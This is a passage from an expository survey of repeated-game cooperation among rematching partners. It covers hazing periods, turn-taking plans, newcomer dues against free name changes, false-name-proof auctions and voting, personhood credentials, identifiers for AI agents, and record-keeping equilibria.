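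Players don't necessarily need the harshest punishment, but Borgs and colleagues prove that finding even one equilibrium of a repeated game is hard too. They take an ordinary one-shot game and add a "kibitzer", who picks one of the players and suggests a different action. That player pays the kibitzer however much more the suggested action would have earned than the one they took. If it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. The kibitzer can make a profit unless the other players are playing an equilibrium of the original game. In any equilibrium of the repeated version, the other players must therefore play an equilibrium of the original game in every round.

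Finding an equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is at least as hard as finding one of a two-player one-shot game. The one-shot problem is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, though finding one seems to be hard. The result also covers approximate equilibria. With restarts, nobody has to compute a punishment, because the victim leaves.

Linear programming works again if the punishers can coordinate their random choices. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) shows how the punishers could do this without a private channel. After someone deviates, they use their moves in the game to exchange an encrypted random number, from which they generate a coordinated punishment that the deviator cannot predict. If public-key encryption is secure and all players have limited computing power and some memory, one can find an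 approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

Many games are easy even without coordination. *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games* (Andersen and Conitzer, 2013) gives an algorithm that picks a few actions at random for the punishers to mix between and computes the most the punished player can still get. After doing this for every player, it searches for an outcome that gives everyone at least as much as they would get if punished. If payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a random punishment usually holds a player to little more than 0.5. In a two-player game, about a quarter of outcomes give both players more than 0.5, so the search usually ends quickly.

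In tests on two-player games, the method was faster than linear programming for eight types of game and slower for ten. It usually fails in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because only the harshest possible punishment works in them. It often works in games with three or more players, for which Andersen and Conitzer knew of no efficient general algorithm.

Players might also reach an equilibrium by learning from experience. Borgs and colleagues' result implies that with three or more players, no efficient general-purpose learning method is always a best reply when everyone else uses it. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) design learning methods that account for how opponents will respond to a player's actions, in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. If all players use these methods, they can learn certain subgame perfect equilibria.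 In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, players who ignore such responses end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round, while two players using tit-for-tat earn 0.6 each. The guarantees require limits on how strategies depend on past play, and one method also requires opponents to change strategy slowly.

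## What changes when the two partners differ in role or payoff?

In the plans considered so far, both partners take the same action in every round. Fleischmann and colleagues let them take different actions, which can help both partners even in a symmetric game. The table for their first example shows a player's own payoff. C1 is full cooperation and C2 is the intermediate level, the reverse of Berker and Conitzer's labels.

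| Player's action | Partner plays C1 | Partner plays C2 | Partner plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 17 | 11 | 1 |

Two partners who play C1 get 8 each, the most they can get from matching actions. If one plays C1 and the other D, they get 0 and 17, for a total of 17 instead of 16. Partners who take turns playing D therefore average 8.5 each. In Berker and Conitzer's game, taking turns would average only 7 each, compared with 8 for full cooperation.

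Partners still need a hazing period. Suppose both play D in the first round and C2 in the second, then take turns getting 17. A player who leaves every partner after collecting the first 17 averages (1 + 2 + 17)/3, or about 6.7. A player whose turn it is to get 0 could get 1 by playing D, but this isn't worth another hazing period.

No single round gives both partners 8.5, so the goal is now a goal sequence, a finite block of rounds that they repeat forever. Its value is a pair of averages, one for each player. Fleischmann and colleagues consider only plans with a finite hazing period followed by such a block, since an algorithm needs a finite description.

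Some games have a stable plan only if partners act differently. Suppose two people work on a series of projects that each have two tasks, and both people get 1 if they do different tasks and 0 otherwise. Either person gains by switching if both plan to do the same task, but not if they divide the tasks.

### Leaving without cheating

Taking turns creates a new temptation, because a player who has just had the better turn may want to leave before the other's turn comes. Fleischmann and colleagues illustrate this with a game called "tightrope walking". The row player's payoff comes first:

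| | Column plays R | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays r | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |
| Row plays c | −100, −100 | 0, 1 |

To stay on the tightrope, partners must play (r, R) or (c, C) in every round. Neither player gains by deviating from either pair, so if relationships ended only after a deviation, any sequence of these pairs would be stable. But if a plan starts with (r, R), the row player can leave after one round and get 1 again from the next partner. A plan that starts this way and stays on the tightrope is therefore stable only if it repeats (r, R) forever, which gives the column player nothing.

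A stable sequence must therefore also deter players from restarting when nobody has deviated. In this game, very patient partners could take turns if they first played one round of (r, C), in which both fall off the tightrope and lose 100 each. Restarting would mean taking that loss again, which neither would want to do just to have the better turn more often.

### Which goals partners can sustain

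Suppose there is a pair of actions that leaves each player with less than their goal average, even if that player deviates from it. Fleischmann and colleagues prove that sufficiently patient partners can then sustain the goal by first playing this pair for long enough.

A player who deviates during the opening gets less than the goal average, even if they do it again with every new partner. Each opening round also gives both players at least a fixed amount g less than the goal average. Once the goal sequence starts, a player can recover some of this shortfall from rounds that favor them or by cheating, but at most the length of the sequence times the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. An opening of T rounds is long enough if Tg exceeds this maximum.

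Now suppose that, for every pair of actions, at least one player can get more than their goal average by deviating. This includes the first-round actions of any plan. That player can deviate in the first round with every partner and always do better than the goal, so no plan can sustain the goal, however patient the players are.

This condition is easy to check because a player's best payoff from deviating depends only on the partner's action. Each partner's opening action can therefore be the one that minimizes the other's best payoff. Partners can sustain a goal if it gives each of them more than their minmax payoff, as in the folk theorem, except that here players don't randomize.

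The theorem leaves open some cases where a player's goal average equals the minmax payoff. Dividing the tasks in the group project is one such case, and it is stable.

Rock-paper-scissors still has no stable sequence when partners can make different moves. If a win is worth 1 and any other result 0, the minmax payoff is 1, but only one player can win each round, so even taking turns to win is not stable. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. This game has no stable sequence for the same reason. It is asymmetric, whereas every symmetric game with two actions per player has a stable sequence.

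Both games lack a stable sequence only because the model requires fixed actions. If everyone chose each action with equal probability in every round, nobody could gain by deviating or restarting.

### Who bears the hazing

For very patient players, the earlier stability condition applies to each player separately. Before every round, each player's accumulated hazing, measured from their own goal average, must exceed their own threshold. A player's hazing cost can be negative, since one partner may get more than their goal average while the other gets less.

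In the market where buyers decide whether to trust sellers, only sellers are tempted to cheat. High effort and trust give each side 1, but a seller who makes low effort when trusted gets 2. Deterring this requires the seller to lose more than 1 first. The smallest sufficient loss comes from beginning with two rounds of low effort and no trust, in which both sides get 0 instead of 1. The buyer also loses 2, despite having no temptation to cheat.

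Sometimes the cheapest hazing is unequal even in a symmetric game. Fleischmann and colleagues' example is "Nose Goes", shown here with a player's own payoffs:

| Player's action | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays H1 | Partner plays H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| H2 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The best goal is for both partners to play C forever. Cheating gains only 1, so one round of hazing is enough. The smallest total loss comes from an opening in which one partner plays H1 and the other H2. They lose 94 and 49, or 143 in total. If both must be treated equally, the smallest loss is 99 each, which happens when both get 0, for instance by playing D. Equal treatment is therefore worse for both partners, even the one who would otherwise have lost 94.

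Fleischmann and colleagues distinguish three standards for judging stable sequences when players are very patient:

- A sequence is Pareto-optimal if no other stable sequence gives one player more in total without giving the other less.
- It is welfare-maximizing if no other stable sequence gives the two players more between them. Every welfare-maximizing sequence is also Pareto-optimal.
- It is limit-utility fair if, from some round on, the remaining payoffs of the two players have the same total.

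Limit-utility fairness ignores the hazing period, so the unequal plan in Nose Goes counts as fair. Welfare includes hazing. In the game where partners take turns, opening with D and then C2 lowers their combined payoff by 28 compared with taking turns from the start. They can reduce this loss to 21 by starting to take turns in the second round, with C2 in place of C1. One partner then gets 11 in that round, and the other gets the first 17 in the next. This much hazing is enough because the partner who waits longer for a 17 needs less of it beforehand.

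Fleischmann and colleagues call taking turns limit-utility fair because both partners get the same average payoff. Under their formal definition, though, whoever gets the first 17 stays ahead by 8.5 in the limit. Partners can close this gap by reversing the order in every second pair of rounds, so that one repeatedly gets 0, 17, 17, 0 while the other gets 17, 0, 0, 17.

Some games have no fair stable outcome. In "Doomed to suffer", the row player gets 1 and the column player 0 if both play P, and any other combination gives the row player 0 and the column player 1. The column player can always get 1 by playing S, so the row player gets 0 in every stable sequence.

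### Finding the cheapest opening

Minimizing the two partners' combined hazing is still NP-hard. If payoffs from unmatched actions are low enough, partners never use those actions for hazing, and the problem becomes the symmetric one, which is NP-hard because unbounded subset sum can be reduced to it.

In the symmetric problem, partners can always play hazing actions in order of their thresholds. This doesn't work when the partners differ, because an action pair may have a low threshold for one player and a high one for the other, so an algorithm has to track both players' totals.

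Fleischmann and colleagues give such an algorithm for goals in which every round has the highest combined payoff in the game. No other round can then give the partners more between them, so their combined hazing never falls. Neither player's total can fall below 0 in a stable plan either, because a player who was ahead of the goal average would leave and start again. If B is the combined hazing in some stable plan already known, the algorithm only has to consider totals between 0 and B:

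1. Start with a total of 0 for each player.
2. From each pair of totals, try every action pair whose thresholds both players meet, and add its hazing costs.
3. Discard the result if the search has already reached those totals, if they add up to more than B, or if either is negative.
4. Among the totals that are high enough for both players to begin the goal sequence, choose those with the lowest sum.

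Discarding repeated totals is safe because partners who reach the same totals twice could have skipped the rounds in between. If the goal sequence has r rounds, the number of pairs to consider is at most proportional to r²B². In the game where partners take turns, r is 2 and B can be 28, so there are at most 1,653 pairs. As in the symmetric case, the running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it grows with the size of the payoffs. With more than two players, it grows exponentially in the number of players.

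The algorithm can also minimize other quantities instead of the combined hazing, such as the larger of the two players' losses. In Nose Goes, this again selects the unequal opening, because its larger loss is 94, compared with 99 for the alternative.

For other goals, partners may be able to undo some of their hazing. Suppose the goal in the first game is for both to play C1 forever. After one round of D and one of C2, each partner has accumulated 13, although any total above 9 would be enough. Taking turns gives a higher payoff than this goal, so every two rounds of turn-taking reduce each partner's total by 1. After six such rounds, both are down to 10 and can switch to C1 permanently.

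This makes it hard to know when to stop searching, because the best plan might require partners to accumulate a huge amount of hazing before they can safely play the actions that undo it. The algorithm still works if we limit how much hazing either player may accumulate, but the best plan could exceed that limit.

### Changing roles

In the main model, everyone keeps the same role with each new partner, so a player with the harsher role in Nose Goes would lose 94 in every new relationship. Fleischmann and colleagues also consider a version in which each rematched player is equally likely to take either role. The expected loss from restarting is then 71.5 for everyone, still far more than the gain of 1 from cheating.

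Random roles can also encourage players to leave. If the goal gives one role a higher average payoff, a patient player in the other role can leave and restart with an even chance of getting the better role. Very patient players can therefore sustain only goals that give both roles the same average payoff. On the tightrope, repeating (r, R) forever is no longer stable, because the column player would leave.

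Checking single deviations is still enough when the partners differ, as long as one checks both roles. According to Fleischmann and colleagues, the hardness result and the algorithm also carry over. They cite earlier evidence that switching roles can promote cooperation. In *Role Assignment for Game-Theoretic Cooperation*, Moon and Conitzer study how to assign self-interested agents to roles so that cooperation is an equilibrium of the repeated game. They give a condition that is easy to check for any given assignment.

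### Random choices and limited patience

Letting partners randomize would make more plans possible, but compliance would be harder to verify. If someone who agreed to cooperate two-thirds of the time defects, the partner can't tell whether this was cheating or chance. Verification is unnecessary when players are indifferent between their actions, as in Vesely and Yang's convention. For other cases, Fleischmann and colleagues suggest cryptographic protocols like Manuel Blum's method for tossing a coin over the telephone.

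*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical solution for ordinary repeated games, where players can't leave. Players test whether the others' past actions fit the agreed probabilities, and punish permanently once there is enough evidence that they don't. One version of the test limits the chance of ever punishing an innocent player, but it deters only players who deviate in the same way every round. Another tests play in separate blocks and deters any kind of deviation, but it doesn't limit the overall chance of punishing an innocent player. Neither carries over easily to games with restarts, because a serial defector could leave before there was enough evidence.

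The algorithm for finding the opening that sacrifices the least payoff, like the one for symmetric plans, doesn't carry over to a fixed discount factor. When partners discount future payoffs, it also matters who gets the higher payoff first. Suppose δ = 0.9 and partners open with D and C2. If they take turns afterwards, the partner who gets the first 17 earns 75.3 in total and the other earns 68.0, compared with 67.6 each if they play C1 forever. Below δ = 8/9, the partner who has to wait would be better off with permanent C1.

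The model also assumes that players leave anyone who deviates. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) drops this assumption and lets learning programs decide when to leave. The programs develop a hazing period of their own, but they play a symmetric prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation yields a higher payoff than taking turns, so they never have to settle who goes first.

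## What do replaceable identities cost, and how can a designer reduce that cost?

In the restart model, both partners start again when a relationship ends. On an online marketplace or forum, a cheater can start again alone by replacing a name that has a bad reputation with a new one. Friedman and Resnick calculate how much cooperation a community loses when its members can do this for free.

### Public records and free names

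In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and play the prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs, so cheating a cooperator yields 2 instead of 1 and leaves the victim with −1. After each round, a share α of the players leave for good and the same number of new players arrive, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average. Players don't discount future payoffs, but the chance of leaving has the same effect as a discount factor of 1 − α.

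The full history of every name is public, but players can take a new name before any round. With a small probability ε, a player mistakenly plays the opposite of the intended action. Players also sometimes lose their names by accident, so the community can't detect cheaters just by counting unexpected newcomers.

If names were permanent, a mild punishment would be enough to deter cheating. Players could defect only against those who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. A cheater would gain 1 now and lose 2 in the next round, so players wouldn't benefit from cheating if α is at most 1/2. Mistakes would do little harm because each punishment would last only one round.

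When new names are free, the cheater avoids this punishment by taking a new name before the next round and meeting a partner who cooperates with apparent newcomers. By repeating this, the cheater gets 2 every round.

A defector gains nothing by taking a new name if everyone responds to any defection by defecting forever. But as with Kandori's contagion strategy, the first mistake then ends all cooperation. Forgiving after a few rounds doesn't solve this problem in a large population. If each of 10,000 players makes a mistake in one round out of a thousand on average, only about one round in 22,000 passes without a mistake, so players would spend nearly all their time punishing one another.

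### Making newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick's alternative is to make a good record valuable by treating newcomers worse than established members:

- Two newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do two established members who have followed the rules.
- When an established member meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates. The established member defects if a random number that everyone can see is below a cutoff q, and otherwise cooperates.
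- If either partner has broken these rules, both defect. Someone who has broken them therefore does best to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

The cutoff should be just high enough to deter cheating. Suppose a cheater returns under a new name in a round when newcomers have to pay dues. With probability 1 − α, the next partner is an established member, and the cheater gets −1 instead of 1. With probability α, the partner is another newcomer. The cheater then gets 1, but would have collected 2 under the old name. Since the cheater stays for another round with probability 1 − α, the expected loss is

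(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] = (1 − α)(2 − α)q.

This must be at least 1, the gain from cheating, so the lowest cutoff that works in a large population with very few mistakes is q = 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

If α = 0.1, q is 1/(0.9 × 1.9), so established members defect on newcomers about 58% of the time. In each round, 9% of players are established members who have met a newcomer, so about 5.3% of all players defect. Each defection raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers the partner's by 2, reducing the total by 1. The average payoff per round is therefore about 0.947, compared with 1 if everyone cooperated. In general, the average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α).

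| Share of players replaced each round | Average stay | How often established members defect on newcomers | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 rounds | 51% | 0.995 |
| 5% | 20 rounds | 54% | 0.974 |
| 10% | 10 rounds | 58% | 0.947 |
| 20% | 5 rounds | 69% | 0.889 |

Each player loses only about half a unit over their whole stay, so the loss per round is large only in communities where players don't stay for long.

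Newcomers' dues take various forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's check to clear before sending the goods, but sent them to established buyers immediately. When people traded cards for the game Magic, those without a reputation had to send their cards first. Early evidence on how much a good reputation was worth on eBay was mixed. Two studies suggested that negative comments lowered selling prices for some kinds of product, but found no clear effect of positive comments. The model assumes that records are accurate, whereas eBay users hesitated to leave negative comments for fear of getting one in return.

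### Why no equilibrium does much better

Friedman and Resnick's Proposition 3 shows that the community can't avoid most of the waste of mistreating true newcomers, who have done nothing wrong. For any α below 0.3 and any target above 1 − α/(2 − α), no equilibrium reaches the target if mistakes are rare enough and the population is large enough that many mistakes still occur each round.

The proof first shows that, in such a population, one more defection hardly changes how players treat the next round's newcomers. Someone who cheats and takes a new name can therefore expect a newcomer's usual payoff. Deterring this requires that established members expect a higher payoff than newcomers, by enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

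It then asks how to create this gap with the fewest defections. Every defection lowers the total payoff by 1, but the effect on each group depends on who defects against whom:

| Defection | Change for newcomers | Change for established members |
|---|---|---|
| Established member against newcomer | −2 | +1 |
| Newcomer against newcomer | −1 | 0 |
| Established member against established member | 0 | −1 |
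| Newcomer against established member | +1 | −2 |

Established members widen the gap the most by defecting against newcomers, as they do under a dues plan. Other plans can do slightly better, for example by waiving dues after a round when nobody defected, but such rounds almost never happen in a large population.

Dues are also less wasteful than a slow start in which both partners get low payoffs. With dues, the newcomer loses 2 and the established member gains 1, so their combined payoff falls by half a unit for each unit the newcomer loses. If both defected instead, each would lose 1, so their combined payoff would fall by two units for each unit the newcomer loses. With α = 0.1, newcomers lose about 1.05 in dues on average and later gain about 0.53 from others' dues.

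### Entry fees and bonds

An entry fee can replace dues altogether. As with the fee for starting with a new partner, 1.11 per name is enough at α = 0.1, when players have a 90% chance of staying for another round.

The fee need not make players poorer on average, because the operator can share each round's fees among those who played in the previous round. Each then receives about 0.11 per round, which adds up to 1.11 over an average stay. But the payments might encourage people to stay after they have lost interest, and anyone who expects to leave early would not recover the fee.

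If the operator keeps the money or gives it to charity, these problems disappear, but poorer people may be unable to join. Friedman and Resnick give an example with α = 0.1 in which a unit of money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to rich ones. The fee would have to be at least 111 to deter rich players, but poor players would pay no more than 10, the value of cooperating for an average stay. At any fee poor players would accept, rich players would cheat and buy new names. Dues have a similar weakness if some players have more at stake in the game itself than others.

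A designer could also require a refundable bond, which each player deposits to get a new name and forfeits after breaking the rules. Honest players lose only the use of their money while it is held, though some may not have enough to deposit. Unlike a simple fee, a bond also requires an authority to decide who has broken the rules.

*Credit and Anonymity* (Schneider and Taudien, 2024) compares fees with reputation in a model of unsecured lending. Borrowers can open any number of accounts, and lenders can see each account's history but not its owner. A new account can borrow only a little, its limit rises as its owner repays loans, and nobody lends to it again after a default. Borrowers don't gain by building up a second account, because it takes time to find lenders and each loan on one account is a missed chance to improve the other.

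Lenders in this model have to offer less than borrowers would be willing to repay, because if every lender offered as much as possible, a good record would be worth nothing and borrowers would default. An account fee that the operator redistributes to borrowers allows more lending than the best reputation system at every stage, even for accounts with the highest reputation. The model's borrowers are all alike, so this comparison leaves out the problem of rich and poor players.

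### One replacement-proof name per person

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary issues at most one to each person for a given "arena", such as a group of related forums. Players defect against anyone using an ordinary name, but they defect against a holder of the special identifier only if that holder broke the rules in the previous round.

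Special identifiers are optional, but everyone wants one because using an ordinary name suggests an intention to cheat. With these identifiers, everyone cooperates except after mistakes, and poor players don't have to pay a fee.

The intermediary needs to know who has already received an identifier, but not which one they received. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature makes this possible:

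1. Ann creates a new pair of keys, a private one for signing messages and a public one that lets others check her signature. The public key will be her new name.
2. She disguises the public key by multiplying it by a number based on a random choice. She signs the request with the key for her real identity and sends it to the intermediary.
3. The intermediary checks who sent the request and whether that person already has an identifier for this arena. If not, the intermediary signs the disguised key.
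4. Ann removes the random factor. She now has a valid signature on her new public key, which the intermediary has never seen.
5. In the arena, Ann shows this certificate and signs messages with her new private key. Others can check both signatures without learning who she is.

A toy version of RSA, a standard signature scheme, shows how this works. To sign a number, the intermediary raises it to the seventh power and takes the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it and taking the remainder in the same way. Suppose Ann's public key is 5 and her random number is 2. She computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder, 7. The intermediary signs 7 and returns 28. Ann divides by 2 to get 14, and 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, so 14 is a valid signature for her key. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits.

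The intermediary could still guess Ann's new name by watching which new name appears soon after her request. Ann can prevent this by waiting a random length of time before using the name. Someone could also obtain several identifiers by borrowing other people's real identities, although most people would be reluctant to lend theirs.

The designer also has to decide how large an arena should be. If one identifier covers all online auctions, a cheater can't escape a bad record by moving to another site. But a broad arena connects activities that people want to keep separate, such as selling children's toys and selling sex toys.

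### Many names at once

The cheaters discussed so far use one name after another, but someone can also use many names at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that bots submitted nearly 18 million comments when US regulators asked for the public's views on net neutrality in 2017. Checking each name's record offers little protection against such attacks, because each name can behave well on its own.

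*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) reviews an approach that allows fake names but removes the incentive to use them. A mechanism, such as an auction or a voting rule, is false-name-proof if no participant ever benefits from using more than one name.

Many standard mechanisms fail this test. Suppose an auctioneer is selling two items that are valuable only as a pair. Bob bids $100 for the pair, and Alice values it at $80. In the generalized Vickrey auction, each winner pays the smallest amount they could have bid and still won, so bidding honestly is optimal for anyone with one name. Alice would lose to Bob under one name, but if she uses two names and bids $80 for one item with each, her bids add up to $160 and she wins both. She pays $20 under each name, the smallest bid that would still have won, so she gets the pair for $40 even though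 Bob values it more.

Selling the pair as a single item in a second-price auction removes the incentive to use false names, but could be wasteful if different people want different items. A better mechanism by Makoto Yokoo sells separate bundles and charges each winner the highest competing bid for a bundle that overlaps with theirs, so buying a bundle in pieces under several names cannot lower the total price. But Yokoo and colleagues proved in 2004 that no false-name-proof auction for several items can guarantee that they go to the people who value them most.

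Voting is harder. With two options, the best false-name-proof rule is to choose an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise flip a coin. If 100 people prefer A and one prefers B, A wins only half the time.

Conitzer and Yokoo describe two ways to do better:

- **Making names slightly costly.** Suppose each vote by which A leads raises A's chance of winning by one percentage point, from 50% at a tie up to 100%. An extra vote is then worth at most 0.01 to someone who values winning at 1, so false names don't pay if each costs more than that. In a large election, this rule usually gives the same result as majority voting.
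- **Checking only some voters.** If A leads by 60 votes to 40, officials can ask 41 of A's supporters to identify themselves. If all 41 turn out to be different people, A has really won. Officials remove anyone who does not respond and count again.

*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) extends the theory of false-name-proofness to other mechanisms in which names have a cost. It also constructs mechanisms in which the total benefit shrinks as more names take part.

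False names also restrict what a designer can do for poorer participants. In *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024) consider auctions of one item that always sell it, treat all bidders alike, charge nothing to those who bid zero and make honest bidding optimal. They prove that, among these, only a second-price auction ensures that bidders never gain from using extra names. A concert organizer who sells cheap tickets by lottery to help fans with less money therefore gives resellers a reason to enter under many names. Some lotteries do meet a weaker standard, which requires only that a bidder not gain on average from extra names when everyone else bids honestly under one name. Otherwise, the organizer needs a way to limit each person to one entry.

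### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose a modern version of once-only identifiers. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing who. It has to meet two requirements:

- Each issuer gives a person at most one credential.
- The holder appears under a different pseudonym on each service. Even if services and issuers share their data, they can't use the credential to connect these pseudonyms.

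When someone signs up for a service, a zero-knowledge proof shows that they have a valid credential they have not yet used there, without revealing the credential. The service can then keep out users it has banned.

A person can get a credential from each of several issuers, so no one has to depend on a single authority. This weakens the limit on names, because a cheater can have five names if a service accepts five issuers. Adler and colleagues think a small, fixed number is a reasonable compromise.

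They also worry that people might sell or lend their credentials, and suggest expiry dates or regular checks to make this harder. If a cheater can rent a new credential for price P, credentials deter cheating no better than an entry fee of P.

People could also use these credentials to vouch for AI agents. An agent could show that it acts for a real person. A person who failed to deal with harm their agents caused on a service would lose the right to verify agents there. The service could also tell when several agents belonged to the same person. As with once-only identifiers, agents without credentials would look suspicious even if credentials were voluntary.

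### Identifiers for AI agents

Identifying an AI agent is harder than identifying a person, because its operator can copy or restart it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system, roughly a single chat session. The instance's ID could include safety test results, past incidents and links to any other instances it created. Someone dealing with the agent would need to know that nobody had altered or forged the ID, and that it belonged to that instance.

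These IDs help investigators trace a harmful action, but an operator can get rid of a bad record by starting another instance. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) likewise gives every copied agent its own ID. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) recommends decentralized identifiers, which use cryptography instead of a central provider to ensure that no two agents share an ID. This keeps agents from being mistaken for one another but doesn't limit how many IDs one operator can have.

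To deter serial defectors, a reputation system has to connect agents to a person or company that can't be replaced so easily. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call this identity binding, which means verifying the person or company's legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. The identity can stay hidden from other users, for instance if an intermediary reveals it only when someone seeks compensation for harm.

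*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one domain, from global ones, which work across the internet. An agent with only local identifiers could leave its record behind by moving to another platform.

### What companies offer in late 2026

The most visible commercial project is World, which issues a proof that someone is human, called World ID, after they visit a biometric scanner called an Orb. In July 2026, the World Foundation raised $52 million by selling its cryptocurrency token (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). It planned to use the money to expand World ID across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign.

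In September, World released an open-source toolkit for zero-knowledge proofs of age and identity (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*). By October, people in more than 150 countries could download its identity app, but they still had to visit an Orb to prove that they were human (EconoTimes, 2026, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*). The same month, World launched tools for banks that include checks on AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

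These launches suggest that businesses see a market for identities that are hard to replace, but we can't infer from them whether such identities make people or their agents more honest.

### Privacy, exclusion and trust in the issuer

Friedman and Resnick did not want to abolish anonymity, since people in an AIDS support group, for example, may need to hide their identity from those they know. Blind signatures and zero-knowledge proofs partly protect this privacy, but Adler and colleagues point out that websites can still track people through their browsers, and that people who don't trust the technology may be afraid to speak freely.

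A second objection is that some people can't get a credential. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Treating everyone without a credential as a likely cheater, as in Friedman and Resnick's equilibrium, would shut these people out. Services could reduce the harm by requiring credentials only for extra features.

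A permanent name also makes a mistaken ban much more serious, because the person banned can't start again under a new one. This is a problem for platforms that ban people for life, but not in Friedman and Resnick's equilibrium, which punishes each offence for only one round.

Finally, everyone has to trust the issuer. Cryptography can hide Ann's name from the intermediary, but it can't stop a dishonest intermediary from issuing identities to people who don't exist. Friedman and Resnick suggest regular audits. They also propose giving one intermediary a monopoly through a public auction, because competing intermediaries would have to share lists of the people they had served. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, partly because a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics.

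Issuers may also have little reason to check carefully. Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. According to a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, the websites TRUSTe certified were significantly less trustworthy than those without a certificate.

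## Can records, tokens or better service reward cooperation without revealing identity?

Permanent names deter cheating by tying a long history to one person, but many people would rather not have such a history. A community can sometimes encourage cooperation without permanent names. Its members might see a short record of a stranger's conduct, pay for help with tokens they earned by helping someone else, or give faster service to people who contribute.

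### Why a list of defections may not be enough

*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) studies a very large population whose members meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma. As before, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + G and the cooperator gets −L. Players see only their partner's record. Records contain occasional mistakes, and players cannot erase their record by changing names.

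Suppose a record lists only a player's own actions. eBay's ratings come close to this, since people rate a partner without knowing how earlier partners treated that person. To discourage cheating, Ann has to defect when she meets Ben, who has a bad record. But her own record then shows a defection, and her next partner can't tell whether she was punishing or cheating.

A recorded defection lowers Ann's total payoff in later rounds by K, whoever her partner was. Against a partner who cooperates, she gains G by defecting, so she cooperates only if K is greater than G. Against a partner who defects, she gains L by defecting too, because she gets 0 instead of −L, so she punishes only if K is less than L. Both conditions can hold only if G < L.

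Clark and colleagues prove that if G is at least as large as L, everybody always defects in any strict equilibrium, where each player strictly prefers the planned action to any other. This rules out cooperation in the original example, where G and L are both 1.

L is larger than G when a player gives up less by cooperating if the partner cooperates than if the partner defects. This is true of animals that mob a predator, because each one runs less risk when others join in. It is also true of two firms that can each charge a high or a low price, if the low price is more than half the high one.

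### When punishment spreads

Even G < L is not always enough. Clark and colleagues also require that two partners never settle for one self-enforcing outcome when another would be better for both. Under this requirement, nearly everyone can cooperate if G < L and either G < 1 or L > G + G², provided that players stay for a long time and records contain few mistakes. Otherwise, nobody cooperates. With G = 1.5, for instance, L must exceed 3.75.

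*Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, II* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019), an earlier working paper, explains why G = 1 matters. Suppose players cooperate only with partners who will cooperate in return. Losing a partner's cooperation then lowers a player's payoff by 1 per round, so to deter cheating, each recorded defection has to lead to more than G rounds of mutual defection. In each of those rounds, the partner also defects and gets a worse record. If G is 1 or more, every defection causes at least one more by somebody else, and cooperation breaks down.

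Some players can slow this process by cooperating even with defectors. Clark and colleagues call these players supercooperators. Everyone else is either a defector, who never cooperates, or a conditional cooperator, who cooperates exactly when the partner will. Players pass through these stages as their records change.

In the plan for games with a large G, players become supercooperators when one more recorded defection would permanently exclude them from cooperation. They have so much at stake that they will accept the loss L to protect their records. Players further from the limit will forgo the gain G to protect their records, but won't accept the loss L. Because supercooperators' records worsen slowly, fewer players end up as permanent defectors. Conditional cooperators then meet fewer defectors, and so defect less often.

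There can't be too many supercooperators, though. Let S be their share of the population. A lifelong defector gets 1 + G from each one, so S(1 + G) must be less than 1, or newcomers would do better by always defecting. Let P be the share of conditional cooperators. Combining their incentives with the rate at which records worsen gives a second condition:

P + S(L − G) > G.

If G is at least 1, this condition can't hold without supercooperators. With the largest possible share of them, S = 1/(1 + G), and no defectors, the left side is L/(1 + G), which is greater than G only if L > G + G².

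### Counting defections

Some workable plans are very simple. If G < 1 < L, players can cooperate with one another when they have an even number of recorded defections and defect when they have an odd number. A player who cheats loses one round of cooperation, defects again in that round, and so returns to an even number.

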